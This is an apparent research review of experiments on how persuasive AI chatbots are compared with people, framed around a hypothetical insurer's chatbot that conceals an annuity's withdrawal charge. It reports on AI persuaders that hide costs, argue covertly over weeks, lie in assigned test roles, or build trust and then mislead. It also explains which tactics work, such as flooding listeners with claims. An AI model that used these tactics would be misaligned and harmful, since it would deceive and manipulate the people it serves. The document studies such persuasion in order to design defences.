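The obvious way to check a claim is to ask another person. The man with the savings might show the annuity chatbot's messages to his daughter, or to a friend who used to work in a bank. This is a better safeguard if they can argue at least as well as the chatbot. Early comparisons suggested that people could, but in more recent ones the AI has done better.

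### From rough equality to a lead

*Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI agents, such as virtual assistants and robot journalists, were about as persuasive as humans overall, but worse at changing what participants intended to do. The paper came out nine months after ChatGPT, so few if any of its experiments can have involved today's kind of chatbot.

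The first studies of language models mostly compared single written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* found that messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted Americans' support for policies such as an assault weapons ban about as much as messages from ordinary people did. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against professional political consultants, with 4,955 American readers. On average, GPT-4's messages shifted opinion 2 to 3 points further, but its clear wins came on positions associated with the political right. It beat the consultants by 4.1 points when arguing that American elections are mostly rigged, but did no better than the consultants when arguing the opposite. The consultants may have had less practice arguing that elections are rigged,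 but a campaign that wanted to spread this false claim would still have done better with GPT-4.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and people (g = 0.02, where g is nearly the same statistic as d). But the average combines very different contests. Seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, most of them from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, while the other five used live conversations with GPT-4 or Claude. Hölbling and colleagues calculate that the model, format and topic together explain 82 percent of the variation between results, but with only 12 results, a calculation like this can fit well by chance.

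*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports 600 live debates, one of the better-known contests of this kind. Each of the 900 participants was assigned a side on a topic, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and was matched with either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

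GPT-4 with this personal information was the most persuasive opponent. The odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's side were 81 percent higher with it than with an uninformed human (95 percent confidence interval 26 to 161 percent). Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64 percent of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81 = 0.64). Without personal information, the odds were 22 percent higher with GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance.

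The published paper presented this as evidence that personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive. An *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) has since fixed a calculation error, and the difference between GPT-4 with and without the information is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). That is consistent with the very small benefit of tailoring in larger experiments. GPT-4 matched or beat its human opponents even though its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage of the debate and they wrote more.

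Another study that Hölbling and colleagues pooled used a quiz whose questions, unlike those about school uniforms, had right answers. The quiz offered a reward to the people taking it. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more by succeeding, tried to talk each of them into a particular answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right one | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong one |
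|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude changed the accuracy of people's answers more than the paid humans did, both when it argued for correct answers and when it argued for wrong ones. The drop in accuracy (15.1 percentage points) was larger than the gain (12.2), but people who start at 70 percent have more room to fall than to rise. In a follow-up, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 was more persuasive than the paid humans only when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up is weaker evidence because its human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

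Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first of the ten questions and shrank by roughly one point per question. Most of the decline came when Claude was arguing for wrong answers. People who had kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments went along with it less often afterwards, but resisting a dishonest human persuader had no such effect. Repeated contact with a dishonest AI may therefore teach people some caution, at least when they know enough to notice the dishonesty. The man with the savings will probably buy only one annuity, so he may not get the chance to learn this way.

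### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 and revised in November, is by far the largest comparison. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, supported the work.

The first three experiments measured how much a written conversation of about 14 minutes shifted opinion on ten British policy positions, compared with a control conversation. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts.

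The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debaters from world championships. The experts could prepare in advance and earn bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | None required | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Won a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship debating, plus about 1.5 hours of live practice | 4.6 |
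| Elite debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI, with feedback | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, and the issues a week ahead | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinion by an average of 13.9 points relative to the control group. Elite debaters outperformed ordinary participants, but by less than half as much as the AI did. The debaters also differed little from one another. The researchers estimate that no individual human persuader in these experiments was more persuasive than the average AI.

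In 71 percent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on supposedly human strengths, such as stories, their partner's values or open questions, than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and the AI still led them by 6.0 points.

For the second experiment, debaters got a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still led by 4.1 points, compared with 4.6 points without coaching. These figures come from separate experiments, so the difference between them is a poor measure of the coaching's effect.

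### Slowing the AI to human speed

The second experiment also included an AI that had to write about as slowly and briefly as a person. Without these limits, the models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters in the first experiment had written 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds.

Delaying the AI's replies was easy, but shortening them was harder, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target each day so that the average over the whole experiment would end up close to the debaters' average:

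new target = (debaters' average − share collected × AI's average so far) ÷ (1 − share collected)

Here "share collected" is the fraction of planned conversations completed. If the debaters averaged 51 words per message and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the AI's new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. In the end, the slowed-down AI averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

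With these limits, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, which put it level with the coached debaters. So the AI's lead over them depends on how much it can write and how fast. It doesn't seem to have understood people better than they did, or at least not in a way that helped when it had to be brief.

The researchers think the number of factual claims per conversation explains most of this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Participants rated the slowed-down AI nearly 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. They also rated it lower for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation, but only by about half as much.

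*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* had already linked the density of claims in AI messages to their persuasiveness. The newer experiments extend the link to people. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness better than the number of words did.

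This is good evidence that claims matter, but the 89 percent figure makes the explanation look more certain than it is. It describes the averages of 13 groups, and individual conversations vary for many other reasons. As in the earlier study, nobody assigned the number of claims. Slowing the AI down reduced its claims, but it also gave participants a minute and a half between messages to think of objections or lose interest. An experiment that varied the delay and the length separately would help distinguish these explanations. For privacy and security reasons, the researchers have released only 24 example transcripts, so outsiders can reanalyze the claim counts but can't recount the claims.

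If claim density is the main cause, extra claims probably bring diminishing returns. The analysis uses a logarithmic scale, on which going from 10 claims to 20 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. If the whole 4.2-point loss came from making fewer claims, doubling the number of claims would add about 2.6 points.

A longer list of claims might be more persuasive because each claim adds a little weight, because the list is more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or because people take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, but a guardian assistant would need to respond to each differently. If one argument persuaded the user, the assistant should find out which one and answer it. If the number of arguments persuaded the user, it might help to point out that a salesperson could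 easily produce 37 claims in favor of almost any annuity.

Another explanation the quiz researchers had suggested for the AI's success was that Claude used very confident words, such as "completely" and "totally". That doesn't seem to explain the later results, because the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and still won.

### Listeners rarely notice inaccurate claims

An automated system extracted the factual claims from the conversations and checked them using web searches. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

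Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The number of accurate claims predicted 75 percent of the variation in how persuasive a group was, compared with 89 percent for the number of all claims. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

Participants' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in these ratings.

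The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because an automated fact-checker's mistakes tend to weaken the measured correlation. Many of the inaccurate claims may also have been minor, such as outdated statistics that few readers would notice. Participants also had little reason to check claims, since they were chatting about public policy for a survey payment, while someone about to hand over their savings might look things up.

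So these results show that people can't rely on noticing errors as they read, but not that people are unable to find errors when they try. The finding fits the conspiracy experiments with GPT-4o, which are stronger evidence on whether truth helps a persuader because they assigned the AI's side at random. The contests with human experts add a direct measure of how little listeners noticed.

### Donations to Save the Children

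The fourth experiment let participants give away real money, because moving a slider on a survey costs them nothing. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

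| | Extra donation relative to the control group (pence) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassers | 6.6 | 1.5 to 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.3 | 16.6 to 26.0 |

Claude raised 14.7 pence more per person than the canvassers did (11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and donors gave more on average. The paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective, which is correct for the central estimates. But the difference in pence is more reliable than that ratio, which is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

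Participants rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They also rated it higher on all seven persuasion tactics the researchers asked about, from emotional appeals to helping people plan what to do next. Claude is unlikely to have been equally good at everything, and people who felt persuaded probably rated it highly on every measure.

In this experiment, Claude was told to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve. Earlier research by several of the same authors found that conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. Claim density may therefore explain changes in opinion better than it explains changes in behavior. A hostile persuader who wanted money could choose a different approach from one who wanted to change someone's politics.

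It is unclear how far the result extends to larger sums, such as a pension. Participants were giving away at most a pound, which they had only just received, to a well-known charity. The canvassers presumably usually work mostly by talking, so typing may have put them at a disadvantage.

### What a human helper can and cannot do

Suppose the man's daughter joins his chat with the annuity chatbot. She is in the same position as the human persuaders in these experiments, probably with less training than most of the experts. If the chatbot makes 37 claims and she needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all will take her well over an hour. A professional fact-checker would be better at this, but the man might still sign before either of them finished.

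A good reason to have an AI defender is that it could check the claims about as fast as the chatbot made them. But the chatbot could answer the defender's objections within a second and add ten more claims. None of these experiments set one AI against another, so they show only that a human defender starts at a disadvantage in a fast text conversation, not that an AI defender would win it.

If both AIs wrote at full length, the man would have to read nearly 600 words every round. The defender might do better to check everything quickly and then write very little. Results from the slowed-down AI suggest that brevity would not make the defender too much less persuasive. Subtracting that AI's 4.2-point loss from the usual 13.9 leaves an effect of nearly 10 points, with about 12 claims in short messages.

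An assistant that controls incoming messages could also slow the persuader down by delaying the chatbot's replies or condensing them, so that the man had time to think. The experiment with the slowed-down AI gives some reason to expect this to help, although it did not test the idea as a form of protection. However, a condensed reply might mention the guaranteed income but leave out the one odd phrase that would have made the man suspicious.

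Human helpers might do better with better tools. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, and people could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a fact-checking organization could paste in prepared answers, and the daughter could ask her own AI to go through the chatbot's claims, then pass on its findings to someone who already trusts her.

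### Strangers, text and willing listeners

That trust is missing from all of these contests, because the human persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade. The researchers acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom people already know. The daughter may need only one sentence to make her father stop and think, but she has to know about the annuity first.

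The contests also took place entirely in writing, but AI can already hold persuasive conversations by phone. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI callers discussed politics with 4,300 American adults. Male-sounding and female-sounding callers showed no meaningful difference in persuasiveness. Because the experiment compared AI callers only with each other, it can't show whether AI or people are better at persuading by phone.

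Speaking instead of typing might help human persuaders by letting them build rapport, though the evidence for this is thin. The researchers who ran the text contests cite earlier studies in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, nonjudgmental listening on video calls added nothing. Slowing the AI down might help more. An AI can write 300 words in a second, but it can't say them much faster than a person can and still be understood. If its lead comes from speed, the daughter would have a better chance of persuading her father by phone than by joining the chat.

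Finally, the participants had agreed to talk for pay, and many people would probably not spend 14 minutes on a stranger's political arguments unpaid. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure is second-hand, but even if the true one were much higher, most people would still be unwilling.

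Several writers think this gap between experiments and ordinary life is large. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to highly persuasive AI, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, Linch (2026) concludes that AI probably does not out-persuade professionals outside the lab. Linch's definition of persuasion includes building relationships and capturing attention, which a paid conversation between strangers hardly tests. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also expects persuasive ability to be harder to turn into real influence than the experiments suggest.

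They are probably right about mass political persuasion, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect. Most of the AI's effect on opinion had also faded when the researchers surveyed participants again months later. But needing a willing listener is less of an obstacle for a chatbot that people seek out. The man with the savings went to the insurer's website himself to get a question answered, and he could sign that same afternoon, before the effect faded.

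## Follow-up surveys and experiments lasting weeks

How much it matters that an effect fades depends on how soon the person acts. The annuity chatbot succeeds if the man stays convinced until he signs, but a campaign that talks to a voter in August needs the effect to last until the election in November.

To measure fading, researchers survey the same people again and work out *retention*, the share of the immediate effect that they can still measure:

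retention = effect at the later survey ÷ immediate effect

If a dialogue lowers belief by 16 points relative to the control group, and the two groups are 8 points apart a month later, retention is 50 percent.

### How much is left after weeks and months

Ordinary fact-checks provide a baseline. Coppock and colleagues tested them in eight experiments with 17,629 people during the 2020 American election season. They first reported that 66 percent of the effect on beliefs remained after a week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. In *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, they lowered the one-week figure to 48.9 percent and withdrew the claim that the effect was still detectable after two weeks.

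The old percentages came from an earlier draft, and nobody updated them when the analysis changed. The two-week claim also depended on a copy-and-paste error in the code, which used answers from the second survey instead of the third. With the correct answers, estimated retention after more than two weeks is 34.3 percent, with an interval from −7 to 76 percent. Only one of the six corrections followed for that long still had a clear effect, and that effect had hardly faded. It corrected a claim that Donald Trump had said "Good" about children being separated from their parents.

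Several teams have also surveyed people some time after they talked with an AI. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots reduced polarization in a representative sample of Americans by 20 percentage points and that the effect persisted for a month. The table lists this result with the fact-checks and the longer follow-ups.

| Study | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retention |
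|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coppock and colleagues, fact-checks | 1 week | About 10 points | About 5 points | 49% |
| Coppock and colleagues, fact-checks on six issues | More than 2 weeks | About 10 points | 4.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 34%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 10 days and 2 months | 16.8 points | Still present | No decay reported |
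| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy opinions, GPT-4o | 1 month | About 10 points | About 4 points | 36% to 42% |
| Walter, polarization | 1 month | 20 percentage points | Still present | — |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans*, policy opinions, AI | Median 10 months (69% returned) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| The same contests, human persuaders | Median 10 months (69% returned) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not distinguishable from zero | 5% |
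| The same contests, donations, AI | About 4.5 months | 21.3 pence | None detected | — |
| The same contests, donations, canvassers | About 4.5 months | 6.6 pence | None detected | — |

The immediate effects for fact-checks and GPT-4o are approximate because they come from other figures in the same papers. For example, Coppock and colleagues report that fact-checks moved attitudes by 0.80 points and beliefs about 13 times as far.

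The conspiracy trial stands out, but its durability result comes only from Study 1 participants, some of whom probably did not return for the later surveys. Costello and colleagues still report in their corrected abstract that the effect remained after two months. The notes accompanying the data don't include a corrected size for it, so the 16.8 in the table is the immediate effect as first published.

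*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI and human persuaders, has the longest follow-up. It invited all participants back in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on policy opinions answered the same questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI still had a detectable effect (1.9 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders did not. The AI's lead over them had shrunk to 1.5 points.

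The remaining effect is small, but it helps answer two doubts about the original experiments. Someone who moved a slider to please the researchers has little reason to keep it there ten months later, so at least part of the immediate effect was probably real. The researchers also thought that the AI's long, rapid messages might have left people no time to think of objections. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. If that explained the AI's effect, it should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it kept at least as large a share of its initial size.

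In the donation experiment, by contrast, neither talking to Claude nor talking to a professional canvasser had a detectable lasting effect on giving. About four and a half months after the conversations, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 pence more the first time.

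### People who don't come back

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but participants decide whether to answer a later survey. If those who were persuaded are more likely to answer, the effect will seem to last longer than it did.

Suppose a dialogue lowers belief by 16 points on average, because half the participants drop 32 points and the other half don't change. A month later, nobody's belief has changed further. Everyone whose belief dropped takes the follow-up survey, perhaps because they enjoyed the conversation, but only half of the others do. The average drop among those who respond is about 21 points, so the effect seems to have grown by a third. If the people whose belief dropped had instead felt embarrassed and stayed away, the effect would seem to have faded.

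The return rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a survey's result is biased. A survey that loses 15 percent of its participants can be more misleading than one that loses 40 percent at random, if nearly all of the 15 percent were people the AI had failed to convince. Random losses make the result less precise but don't bias it.

The researchers who ran the contests recalculated the immediate effects using only conversations for which they also had a later answer, so the immediate and later figures describe the same people. People who had talked to an AI returned at about the same rate as people who had talked to a human. The researchers also gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and calculated how far uneven dropout could have distorted the result. The AI's lead over the human persuaders remained in both checks.

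That is good evidence for the lead, but somewhat weaker evidence for the 1.9 points, which also depend on who returned from the control group. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments.

### A half-life for persuasion

With only two measurements, any account of what happened in between needs an assumption. A convenient one is exponential decay, in which an effect loses the same proportion of what is left in every month. Its half-life, the time it takes to halve, is then:

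half-life = delay × ln 2 ÷ ln(immediate effect ÷ later effect)

For the AI in the contests, this gives 10 × 0.693 ÷ ln(12.9 ÷ 1.9), or about 3.6 months. About two thirds of the effect should then be left after 2 months:

0.5^(2 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 0.68

The half-life is uncertain even if the assumption is right. It would be 2 months if the later effect were 0.4 points, the bottom of the interval, and about 5 months if the effect were 3.3 points. The ten-month delay is also a median, and some people returned after only five months.

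If belief in conspiracy theories followed the same curve, the 16.8-point effect in Study 1 would have fallen to about 11.5 points after two months. A 5-point loss should probably have been visible, since the immediate estimate was accurate to within about 3 points, although dropout makes later estimates less precise. So the reported effect lasted somewhat better than this half-life predicts.

The assumption looks doubtful, however. With a half-life of 3.6 months, 83 percent of the effect should remain after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their British participants again after a month, only 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

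A steep early drop followed by a long, slow decline is more likely. Combining the two experiments, with 39 percent left after one month and 15 percent after ten, gives a half-life of a little over six months for whatever survives the first month. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different models and policy questions. But the pattern would make sense if people forget most details of a long conversation within days and keep a general impression for much longer.

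On this curve, about 35 percent of an effect would remain after two months, so the conspiracy trial should have found about 6 points instead of 17. That much larger discrepancy needs an explanation.

### Do factual beliefs last longer than opinions?

One possible explanation is that people retain a newly learned fact longer than a newly formed opinion. Someone who learns why a particular photograph of the Moon landing looks the way it does can't easily go back to finding it suspicious. An opinion about tax depends on many considerations, and what the person reads after talking to an AI can soon outweigh the AI's argument.

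Costello and colleagues tested dialogues after the first attempt on Donald Trump's life, and the effect carried over to beliefs about the second attempt two months later, which fits this explanation.

Most of the other evidence suggests that a correction doesn't last just because it concerns a matter of fact. Half of the effect of fact-checks had gone within a week. Some of the effects of AI conversations on climate scepticism and on beliefs about wind farms had also faded by the later surveys.

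People in the conspiracy dialogues may also remember more than readers of ordinary fact-checks because they explained their own reasons, had those reasons answered and spent more than eight minutes on the subject. They already believed the theory before the study, so they may have had a stable view to revise, whereas many people who read a fact-check have barely heard of the claim.

What happens after the conversation may matter more. A voter in an election year hears arguments about immigration every week, many of which will push them back towards their old opinion, but few people hear a new argument about the Kennedy assassination between one survey and the next. If this explains the difference, a correction would last only while the person was out of reach of anyone promoting the false belief, and an active hostile persuader would reach them.

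An experiment that could settle the question would randomly assign people to the same kind of dialogue about either a factual claim or a policy, then survey them after one, two and six months. It would also need to record what they read in the meantime.

A factual correction can last and still barely change how people feel. In the corrected results from Coppock and colleagues, fact-checks changed people's ratings of the politicians and institutions involved by only 0.80 points. The original article reported less than a quarter of a point because a programming mistake had mixed in respondents who never saw the claim in question. If a guardian assistant refutes a rumor about a user's colleague, the user may accept the correction but dislike the colleague almost as much as before.

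*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a different asymmetry. In conversations about housing, immigration and the economy, an AI tried to either strengthen or weaken people's existing views. Its attempts to weaken them lowered people's confidence for up to 21 days, but its attempts to strengthen them showed no sign of raising it. One likely reason is that people who already hold a view have less room to become surer of it. Still, it may be easier to make people doubt what they know than to get them to adopt a new belief.

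### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues in secret

All of these follow-ups measure how much of the effect remains after a conversation that people agreed to have. A chatbot that someone uses every day could instead push their views slightly each time. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the cumulative effect of such pushes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

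Researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified version of the chatbot. The third also used the unmodified version, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a two-choice question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. These are changes in the share of people giving a particular answer, so the 21 can't be compared directly with the 10 or 13 points in the other experiments, which are averages on a 0 to 100 scale.

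If the three groups were about equal in size, each had a little over a thousand people, and an effect as small as 0.034 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Their study supports one plausible answer to Tadepalli's question of why AI's persuasiveness in experiments hadn't shown up elsewhere. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Paid experiments guarantee that participants receive the message. In ordinary use, most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, so a chatbot secretly trying to change their views on it has few chances if it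 waits for them to raise the subject.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between the two methods, though. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect may still have been fresh when the researchers measured it, whereas some of the secret arguments would have been weeks old. After a month or two, the 21 percentage points might well have shrunk to about 7.

The secret chatbot also had to wait for the subject to come up and then be subtle about it. The experiment can't show which of these handicaps mattered more. If it was mainly the waiting, a hostile persuader could raise the subject itself, at some risk of being noticed. If it was the subtlety, the persuader would have to choose between staying hidden and having much effect, which would help defenders a lot.

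This is among the most reassuring evidence about a hostile assistant in daily use, at least for politics. It is less reassuring when the user raises the subject and wants an answer, as the man with the savings did. The insurer's chatbot could make its recommendation openly and needed to hide only the withdrawal charge.

### What fading and repetition mean for each side

The fading of persuasion's effects protects people only from persuaders who need a lasting change of mind. Save the Children kept the money Claude had raised, and the man would still be bound by his contract even after those effects faded.

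A waiting period would help if his enthusiasm faded as fast as the British participants' opinions did, and buyers can cancel many annuity contracts in the first few weeks. But the chatbot misled him by not mentioning the charge, and he would still not know about it after forgetting the sales pitch. He would also need to look at the contract again, and a guardian assistant could remind him to do so a few days before the cancellation deadline.

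A persuader who does need a lasting effect can come back. Suppose each conversation adds the same amount, and a fixed share of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total levels off at:

total effect = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − share that survives)

If one conversation a month shifts people by 10 points, and 39 percent of the accumulated shift survives each month, the total would level off at about 16 points. If 83 percent survived, as the simple half-life implies, the total would reach nearly 60 points. That is hard to believe, because people run out of room on the scale and the AI runs out of new arguments. The researchers who ran the contests say repeated conversations still need testing. The eight-week experiment shows only that repetition adds little when each attempt to persuade is weak and the attempts are infrequent.

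A guardian assistant can also repeat its warnings, and it has an advantage over most hostile persuaders because its user chose to have it. Its effect doesn't need to last if it can warn the user again when the decision comes up. Even a correction that lasts a few weeks can be enough when the danger is brief. Uko (2026) notes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that in 2020 the story that 5G towers were spreading the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks. People who doubted the story for just that spring would have had less reason to take part in them.

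Old beliefs are harder for an AI assistant to correct. When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o correct people whom an AI had just misled, participants gave their new ratings immediately after the correction, so the study didn't measure whether the falsehood or the rebuttal would fade first. If the rebuttal fades first, belief in the falsehood could rise again without further effort from the persuader, and the assistant would have to notice this months later, with no suspicious message left to react to.

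## Experiments on whether people can tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one

A guardian assistant can repeat its warnings, but they help only if the user listens. Ideally, people would follow an adviser when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A hostile persuader could exploit the way people learn whom to trust by giving good advice for months and then misleading them about something important.

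Most persuasion experiments can't show how people learn whether an adviser is reliable, because each participant talks to the AI once and never finds out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four preregistered experiments in which people took advice from the same adviser five times.

### Thirty questions and five conversations

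Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. Many had a tempting wrong answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that is speeding up (forwards). Another described a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asked when the jar was half full (day 9). In the first experiment, participants got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing.

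Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually for a minute or two. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the group. In every group, it agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, so people couldn't judge it by how often it agreed with them. In the fifth conversation it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

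The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to lie. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong, but they received no payment for being right. Some saw the correct answer after each conversation ("feedback" in the table below). The last three columns show how many people switched in the fifth conversation, grouped by the adviser's record in the first four.

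| Experiment and adviser | Average confidence in own answer | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: One-line hint | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
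| 3: One-line hint | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Conversation with a person | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Some people would have switched without any persuasion, especially if they had been guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this from a person's confidence:

chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

Someone who is 20 percent confident would switch 40 percent of the time. The first two experiments used questions that people were unsure about, so their baseline is roughly 40 percent. In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each person was most confident about and had answered correctly. For that question, the baseline was about 3 percent and the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

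### What feedback changed

People learned to tell the advisers apart when they were given feedback. In the third experiment, an AI that had always been right persuaded 67 percent of people in the final conversation, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference to how many people it persuaded. In the second experiment, the AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 percent of people, compared with 90 percent for the one that had been right four times. In the third, the always-wrong AI persuaded slightly more people, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

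The groups were small, typically 35 to 60 people, so the experiments could have missed an advantage of about 10 points for the reliable adviser, though not one as large as the 46 points seen with feedback. A bigger limitation is that the first three experiments used 123, 128 and 420 psychology students at one American university. The fourth recruited 386 adults online, but all its decision-makers got feedback. The evidence that people can't judge an adviser *without* feedback therefore comes entirely from students answering puzzles.

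The students did notice some of the errors. When the AI disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. But rejecting false answers did not make them more wary of the AI in the fifth conversation. They may have been sure enough of their own answers to keep them, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

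Even with feedback, people sometimes followed an adviser they considered unreliable. In the first experiment, people advised by the always-wrong AI rated how often it had been incorrect at 5.6 out of 7, yet 61 percent of them switched to its final answer. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, rating honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) about equally likely. The difference matters because an adviser that makes honest mistakes may still be worth consulting if the user checks its answers, but the user should stop consulting one that is lying.

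### Trust earned and then abused

In the first experiment, when an AI with a perfect record argued for a false answer in the final conversation, it persuaded 23 of 24 people, or 96 percent. This suggests that a hostile AI could build up trust and then exploit it, but with so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80 to 99 percent.

Earned trust also explains little of it. These people were unsure of their answers, and similar students in the second experiment who didn't know the AI had always been wrong were nearly as easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and is lost rather than gained.

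That fits people who are unsure, but the third experiment suggests that trust can also grow. An AI that had always been right talked 38 percent of people out of a confident, correct answer if they had received no feedback, and 67 percent if feedback had confirmed its earlier answers. The researchers assigned feedback at random, and with about 50 people in each group, the 29-point gap is unlikely to be chance, although this was not one of the preregistered comparisons. The fourth experiment provides weaker evidence of an increase. The AI persuaded 74 percent of people in their first conversation, before it had a record, and 90 percent after four confirmed right answers.

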